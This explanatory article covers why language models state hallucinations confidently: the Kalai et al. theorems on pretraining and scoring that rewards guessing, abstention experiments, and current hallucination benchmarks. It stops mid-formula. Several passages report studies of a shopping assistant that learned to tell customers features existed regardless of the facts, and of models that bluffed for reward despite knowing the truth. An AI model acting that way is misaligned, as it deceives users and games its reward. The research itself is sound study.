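# Confidently Stated Hallucinations from Language Models and Why Users Over-Trust Them

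## What a confidently stated hallucination is

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Chatbots have invented court rulings and references to articles. They usually phrase these inventions exactly as they phrase true statements, so the inventions are hard to notice.

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and they report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the letters most commonly stand for the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek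 began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong; a correct one would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain.

None of the chatbots searched the web, said "I don't know" or asked where the letters had come up. The three answers look suspicious side by side, but a person normally asks only one chatbot, and any of these answers would seem plausible alone. ChatGPT hedged slightly by saying that the letters mean different things in different contexts, but that doesn't tell the reader that the expansion was made up.

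### How a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the program until it predicts a very large body of writing well. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions.

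To write a reply, the program picks one of the likelier next words, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities again for the longer text. It repeats this until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it.

This loop doesn't check sentences against the world unless the developers have connected a search engine or a database. Very often that does no harm. As Routledge notes in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. But the training text presumably contained few expansions of "PGGB", or none that the model learned. Given "PGGB stands for", the program still computes probabilities for the next word, ranks some word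 starting with P near the top, and continues from there to a fluent and specific answer.

### What counts as a hallucination, and what does not

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition at the head of this section also includes statements with no basis in the sources, because people often ask a model about a document they have given it. If a summary of a medical record mentions a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the record, the summary contains a hallucination, even if the patient later turns out to be allergic.

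OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. An abstention is a response that doesn't attempt an answer, such as "I don't know". The three chatbots could have abstained on PGGB without harming anyone.

Some errors have other origins. A model that names a minister who resigned last month is out of date, but its answer had a basis and was once correct. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, where they call a model that repeats a mistake from its training data "misinformed". Newer or better sources would fix both kinds of error, but would help less when a model produces an answer without any source.

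A reasoning slip is also different, because the model has everything it needs for the right answer but gets the steps wrong. One example, from Kalai and colleagues, is the claim that there are 3 Ls in "SPELL". Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard for them. The line between reasoning slips and hallucinations is not sharp, and Kalai and colleagues call the miscount a hallucination that arises from a poor representation of the problem rather than from a missing fact. The difference matters to readers because they can recount the letters in "SPELL" but cannot tell that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is wrong just by looking at it.

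To lie, a speaker must know or believe the truth and assert something else in order to deceive. Nothing suggests that any of the three chatbots had the right expansion of PGGB available and withheld it. Models can also produce statements that contradict information they have, and an experiment on this is described below, but ordinary hallucinations can be explained without this.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

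Everyday speech uses "confident" for several things that can differ widely in a single exchange with a chatbot.

Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Researchers can estimate it, for instance by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of the reply. Users normally don't see it. Stated confidence is how sure the wording of the answer sounds, or the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

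Suppose a model's internal confidence that a drug's standard dose is 20 mg is only 40%, but it replies, "The standard dose is 20 mg." The stated confidence is close to total. The reader goes by the wording and comes away 90% sure, which is the perceived confidence.

OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong and all confidently worded. They also asked for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates. A model with nearly all its probability on one title would have kept returning that title, so the variation suggests that the chatbot's internal confidence was low even though its stated confidence was high. A user who asked only once would not have seen this variation.

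Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model holds 100 claims at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 95 are right, it is underconfident, which is a less dangerous fault. In the standard analogy to weather forecasting, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Calibration can't be judged from a single case, whether a wet day or a wrong acronym.

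Predictions can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

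The test applies separately to each kind of confidence. A model's internal probabilities might match its accuracy quite well while every reply has the same assured tone. In that case, the system contains information that would have warned the reader, but the reply leaves it out.

### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room. A language model answering a typed question perceives nothing, and clinicians in particular have objected to the term. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton proposed "confabulation" in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, as the medical news site AuntMinnie reported in *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used the same example to argue for more careful metaphors. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing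 Carefully*, again recommends "confabulation", arguing that "hallucination" wrongly implies an error of perception.

Confabulation means producing false memories that fill a gap. It occurs in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and patients typically believe what they say. De Boer and colleagues see the same pattern in chatbots, which fill gaps with coherent, plausible material without intending to deceive. They would reserve "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or noisy. They acknowledge that chatbots and patients are alike in observable behaviour but not in mechanism, because a language model has no autobiographical memory to lose.

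The term "confabulation" implies an honest error and directs attention to outside checks, since the source of the error cannot be relied on to catch it. It also implies the sincere conviction of a confabulating patient, which is doubtful here because the three dissertation titles suggest a system that worded its answers firmly despite low internal confidence.

Other authors prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect. Philosophers at the University of Glasgow applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process that rewards convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy produces "bullshit without bullshitter".

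Routledge rejects this on two grounds. First, Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and a chatbot has none. Indifference to truth isn't enough, since an actor rehearsing lines is also indifferent to their truth but isn't bullshitting. Second, models track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps a walker find geographic north while responding only to the Earth's magnetic field. The second objection seems stronger. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts recur throughout the training text, but they are less reliable on obscure birthdays. Calling every output bullshit doesn't explain this difference or help a reader decide which answers to check.

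Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn part of the quarrel into a measurement. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's internal confidence that a statement is true, p, with what the model explicitly claims, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between the model's claims and its internal confidence across many statements. If the claims closely follow the internal confidence, r is near +1 and the index is near 0. Any errors the model makes are then honest mistakes. If the claims consistently reverse the internal confidence, as they would for a liar, r is near −1 and the index is again near 0. An index near 1 means that the claims hardly depend on internal confidence, which is Frankfurt's indifference to truth.

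They also ran a test in which Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, acted as a shopping assistant. The model had information that a product had the feature a customer wanted, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The researchers compared the model's claims before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction.

| What the model had been told | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
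|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, the assistant told customers "yes" most of the time whatever the facts were. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's claims no longer depended on the truth, even though the model had not become much more confused about it. The model was old, small and trained to please customers, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The experiment does show that a language model can make honest errors ("confabulation") or be indifferent to the truth ("bullshit"), and that researchers can tell the two apart.

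"Hallucination" is still the usual word in the technical literature. It does little harm as long as people use it to describe a kind of output and not what happens inside the model.

### From a guess to an action

A false sentence on a screen costs nothing until somebody uses it. Four events lead from the one to the other.

A confidently stated hallucination is a guess that a language model words as a fact. The model gives a specific answer even though no answer has a high probability, largely because training and testing reward guessing over abstaining. Readers can't identify the guess from its wording, because the model uses phrases such as "most commonly stands for" with both facts and inventions. They treat the confident wording as evidence of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic, and may act on the answer. For example, an investor might look for shares in the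 "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which the model made up.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. It is a behaviour, so it differs from perceived confidence, which is a belief. A hurried reader can doubt an answer and still use it. Overreliance is also narrower than trust in general, because it doesn't include accepting correct answers. One contributor is automation bias, which predates chatbots. PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* describes it as a tendency to favour information from automated systems over other sources.

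The chain can break at any point. The model might abstain, the answer might include an accurate warning, the reader might doubt it, or a check might catch the error before anything depends on it. How much a break matters depends on what the reader was about to do. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

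## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why chatbots often guess when they have no good answer. First, pretraining teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible text, and would do so even if every sentence in the training data were true. Second, later training could remove this habit, but developers compare their models mostly on tests that reward guessing by penalizing a wrong answer no more than a blank.

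Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did this work at OpenAI with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They released a preprint in September 2025 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. The part about pretraining is a mathematical proof, while the part about tests is an argument from incentives and is more disputed.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

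The proof links the task of writing a valid text to the task of judging whether a given text is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid?", or IIV. Their hypothetical test is half valid texts from the training data and half random errors. Some items are easy to judge, such as the misspelled "Greatings. How kan eye help?" But in another example, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error, and nobody could tell which is which from the wording.

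Any language model can be used to classify texts in this test. It counts as classifying a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, which is the chance of picking any particular error at random.

Theorem 1 then ties the model's mistakes as a writer to its mistakes as a judge:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the pretrained model is an error.
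- err_iiv is the share of the test that the same model gets wrong when it acts as a judge.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- δ measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the cutoff, p(T) their total probability in the training distribution and p̂(T) their total probability in the model, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

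The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much an error adds to the judge's error rate and to the writer's. When the model rates an error above the cutoff, accepting it adds 1/(2|E|) to the judge's error rate, since errors fill half the test and are all equally likely. The writer produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to its own error rate. The judge also wrongly rejects valid texts below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, the probability missing from those texts must have gone to errors that are also below the cutoff. The term |V|/|E| allows for the small amount of probability those valid texts still have.

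A single unknown birthday illustrates the theorem. Suppose the only possible texts are the 365 dates. One is valid and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. A model without any information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff, so when used as a judge it rejects them all. This is correct for the errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

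### Why the result concerns pretrained models

The theorem allows for a model that never makes an error because it replies "I don't know" to everything. If the training text usually gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text hardly contains. Its δ is then close to 1, so the theorem's lower bound on its error rate is negative.

This argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to real text. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too much total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1 and readjusting the rest would reduce the loss, so the model would not yet be at a local optimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero at an optimum.

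Later training optimizes for goals other than matching the training text and often damages calibration, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's preprint describes a trivial system that would not hallucinate. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors. This makes the result stronger, because real training data are full of mistakes that a model can copy, which would probably raise the error rate further. However, "error" has a technical meaning here. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala from which this one grew, points out that a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the source of documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate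 whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 is abstract, since nobody can list all plausible errors, but Kalai and colleagues use it to derive a rule based on a quantity that can be counted. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The 20% figure is their illustration, not a measurement of a real training set.

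The rule builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species she has seen only once. By Turing's estimate, her next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species new to her. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model asked about those people still names a date about as often as the training text would, and the date is nearly always wrong.

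The full statement, which is Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The correction for N can put the guaranteed minimum well below the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the minimum is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

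Kalai and colleagues prove the bound by treating any birthday missing from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training. They can do this because a missing birthday cannot have influenced the model. No algorithm can then beat chance at guessing it. They also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so there is little room to improve the bound.

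Real facts only partly fit the bound's assumptions, which are that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of all other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. Birthdays fit these assumptions, but most medical or legal facts fit them badly because they are related in ways that a model can learn. For the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is about zero, so the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues note that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

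Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data) don't easily explain them. Few paper titles should be singletons, because authors advertise their work and its title tends to appear on web pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues reply that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, and they suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

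Theorem 1 also applies to poor models, such as an old kind of language model that predicted each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on.

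### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from making things up. This has reduced hallucination a good deal, and the incentive argument is about why some remains.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. Giving it scores 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Answering still scores higher on average when the chance is 6%, or 1 in 365 for a random guess at a birthday. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice as long as some answer could be right, however unsure the model is.

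Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini also gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, nearly four times GPT-5-mini's 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that influential leaderboards used in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6. Developers use these scores to choose training data, model designs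 and algorithms, so it is hard to persuade a company to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations but lowers the scores.

### Error penalties and open rubrics

The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose again that an answer is 60% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice.

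In general, an answer with a probability q of being right has an expected score of q − L(1 − q). This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

q > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

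Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues don't claim as their own. They add an open rubric, which states in the test question how errors and abstentions will be scored. Students usually know whether they lose marks for wrong answers and guess accordingly, but a language model normally gets only the question. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't tell whether to answer when it is 50% confident or only when it is 90% confident, and no single policy is best for both cases. Kalai and colleagues also propose putting stated penalties into the tests that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence alongside hundreds of accuracy tests.

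Telling a model whether to guess can change its behaviour a lot. GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions on SimpleQA had kept it from ranking first on accuracy. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini. Its errors also rose, to 76.7%.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a cure for hallucination. They used SimpleQA and four models that were at the frontier in early 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The cure was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. It returns the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

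The researchers ran each model with and without the check, on the bare questions and with the scoring rule stated, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores per question for penalties 0 and 1. Each cell shows the score for the model alone, then the score with the check.

| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
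|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score in the penalty-0 column with the rule unstated, which is ordinary accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. But the check also made every model more reliable by reducing its share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns. That share fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

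When the rule was stated, the check improved all four models at all four penalties. The improvement at penalty 0 is partly due to the study's design, however. Abstaining makes no sense at that penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 there come from choosing between guesses.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they had been told the rule. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at penalty 3 means a model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

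### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

This evidence shows that guessing raises scores when models are graded on accuracy, but it doesn't prove that such grading made the models guess. The SimpleQA experiment can't prove that, because it didn't train any models. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They are supposed to influence models through developers' choices, which outsiders can't observe. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, lists "rewards favor answering" as one of five hypotheses and recommends experiments that assign different rewards at random and measure hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

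Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the reward during training on small models. In one task, a model sees a short computer program and must say whether it is correct. If the model says "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker tests. If it says "correct", it is rewarded without any check. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" is therefore always rewarded, while the honest answer earns a reward only if the model finds an input that makes the program fail.

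One model produced valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before this training. Honesty should therefore earn more reward on average than bluffing if the reward for a valid counterexample is more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for a bluff. Across seven conditions, no training run above this break-even point ended in systematic bluffing. Runs below it could collapse into bluffing unless the model improved quickly enough at the honest task. On a logic puzzle with the same structure, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity could still recover the true verdict after the model had stopped giving it. Those models still had the information they needed, and bluffed because it earned more reward.

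One of the seven conditions rewarded a small model for saying "I don't know" to grade-school maths problems. The model kept answering as long as answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, it ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. Training had produced the same threshold t described earlier. The reward for honesty can also be too high. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the expected reward for an honest answer at three times that for a bluff, their two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

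The evidence on invented references is more mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve snapshots of open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% after pretraining alone to 56.7% after the later stages. Asking for citations raised the rate from 39.5% to 68.9% in models with later training, but lowered it from 15.8% to 2.5% in models with pretraining only.

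This evidence for the incentive account is weaker than it looks. Pretrained models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a source. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and earns no reward for guessing. Naboulsi had also predicted in advance that fabrication would rise most on questions about real but obscure works, where he expected the incentive to fabricate to be greatest, but it did not. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", since simply following requests for citations could produce the same pattern.

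A rival explanation, from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), is that models often lack internal information that distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. The paper points to errors that models make with high internal confidence, and to truth detectors that work on one kind of question but fail on another. If that is right, a penalty can make a model more cautious overall but can't direct that caution to the answers that are wrong.

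Naboulsi trained a detector on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, using general true and false statements. It failed to identify the model's fabricated citations, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on citations scored 0.89 on new questions. This shows that the model's internal activity contained a usable signal about its own fabrications, but a narrow one that the detector trained on general statements missed.

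OpenAI argues that a model can identify questions it can't answer more easily than it can learn to answer them. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This argument is plausible for whole subjects, but less so for an obscure fact within a familiar subject.

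Bottman and Oblomkov showed that rewards can teach a model to bluff or to abstain. Researchers don't yet know how much of the hallucination in large commercial models comes from such rewards and how much comes from ignorance that the model can't detect. Developers also don't always put accuracy scores first, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini.

### Whether models act on a stated penalty

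Open rubrics also raise the practical question of whether models follow the rule they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve snapshots of small open models and found that abstention depended far more on whether the prompt offered a phrase for it than on the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when the rate should have risen.

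Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate their own chance of being right. He showed them a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. So a rise in abstentions under an open rubric doesn't necessarily mean that the model has weighed the stakes.

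Larger models do better, but not by much. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalties for wrong answers on hard questions and found that models mostly kept answering, so their scores turned strongly negative. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Yet that confidence was often informative, and the models would have scored better if an outside rule had used it to decide for them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models on an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

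These results are stronger evidence against open rubrics as an immediate solution than as a test. Kalai and colleagues defend them as a test because a negative score exposes overconfidence that an accuracy score would hide, and gives developers a reason to fix it. They acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to everyday use.

### How often current models hallucinate

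The four models in the SimpleQA experiment are now old. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a better guide to the models of late 2026. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An October 2026 update dropped the questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

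The test reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with L = 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives partial answers or abstains on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 51% to 63%. Of the questions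 it answers either rightly or wrongly, it gets 12 out of 91 wrong, or about 13%.

When the most knowledgeable model on the list lacks the right answer, it still guesses wrong more often than it declines to answer. A reader who takes its answers at face value will be misled on about 12 of every hundred questions of this difficulty.

The lowest hallucination rates belong to other models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has 8%. A low rate is no sign of knowledge, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Here is an invented small model beside Fable 5.2:

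| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Partial or abstained | 9 | 87 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong among questions answered right or wrong | 13% | 62% |

The small model has a far lower hallucination rate, even though most of what it asserts is false. The measure can also make strong models look unreliable. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

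Argon's 4% is more impressive than LFM3's 8% if Argon also answers many questions, and the published rankings limit how many it could have answered. The top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and an accuracy much above 65% would have placed in the top three, so Argon's accuracy must be around 65% or lower, at least 14 points behind Fable's best. Its errors make up at most 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share.

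Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable scores 79 − 36 = 43 points per hundred questions. With a penalty of 9, it scores −29, which is worse than the zero a model would get by never answering. A cautious model with, say, 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones would score 44 and 32 under the same penalties. The leaderboard's ranking assumes that an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, which is reasonable for a quiz but hardly reasonable for a question about a drug dose.

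Mainstream tests appear to be moving in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In its legal test, Artificial Analysis now checks models' documents against the source files and gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement included a hallucination rate from an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement for *Fortune*. The rate was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in a copy from 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the evening of the next day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

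For a few hours, Astra seemed to hallucinate about a fifth as often as its predecessor, and before and after that, about a third as often. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had made corrections to give its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That may well be true, but a variation of a few points is as large as the figure itself.

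Outsiders can't tell whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% was luck, because OpenAI has published so little about the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the model's technical documentation "doesn't even include the number of test items". If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.2 points either way, and the drop would need another explanation. With 100 questions, the margin would be nearly 4 points, and the drop could be luck.

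The choice of denominator matters just as much. Fable 5.2 gave 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, so its error rate is 12% of all questions, 13% of those it answered, or 57% of those it did not answer correctly. Nobody can tell whether Astra's 4.2% is better or worse than Argon's 4% without knowing which denominator OpenAI used, how hard the questions were and how often Astra abstained.

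## Why the wording of an answer hides the model's uncertainty

Readers usually can't tell when to discount an answer as a guess, because the model turns its probabilities into words and doesn't show the numbers. In the earlier drug dose example, the model would print the same sentence whether its internal confidence was 40% or 99%. Readers see this uncertainty only if the model also produces words such as "I'm not sure", which depends on its training.

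*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* shows that the probabilities models assigned to their answer tokens carried a usable signal of doubt that their stated confidence mostly did not reflect. It compares the two measures on 2,487 US medical exam questions, using models from 2024 or earlier. The typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1-70b to 100% for GPT-3.5, and it stayed above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. The token probabilities were also high, but in every model they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options.

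### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

Researchers can look at the token probabilities directly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the answer's first token and the gap between the two likeliest tokens. If a model gave "20 mg" a probability of 40% and "10 mg" 35%, the gap would be only 5 points. These numbers measure confidence in a piece of text, which isn't quite the same as confidence in a claim. A model that splits its probability between "Britain" and "the UK" looks unsure even though both answers mean the same thing. The first token may also be an empty word, so Simhi and colleagues had to skip openings such as "The" and "answer" to reach the relevant token.

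Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one version of this, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Britain" and "the UK" count as one, and then measures the spread:

SE ≈ −(1/C) × Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

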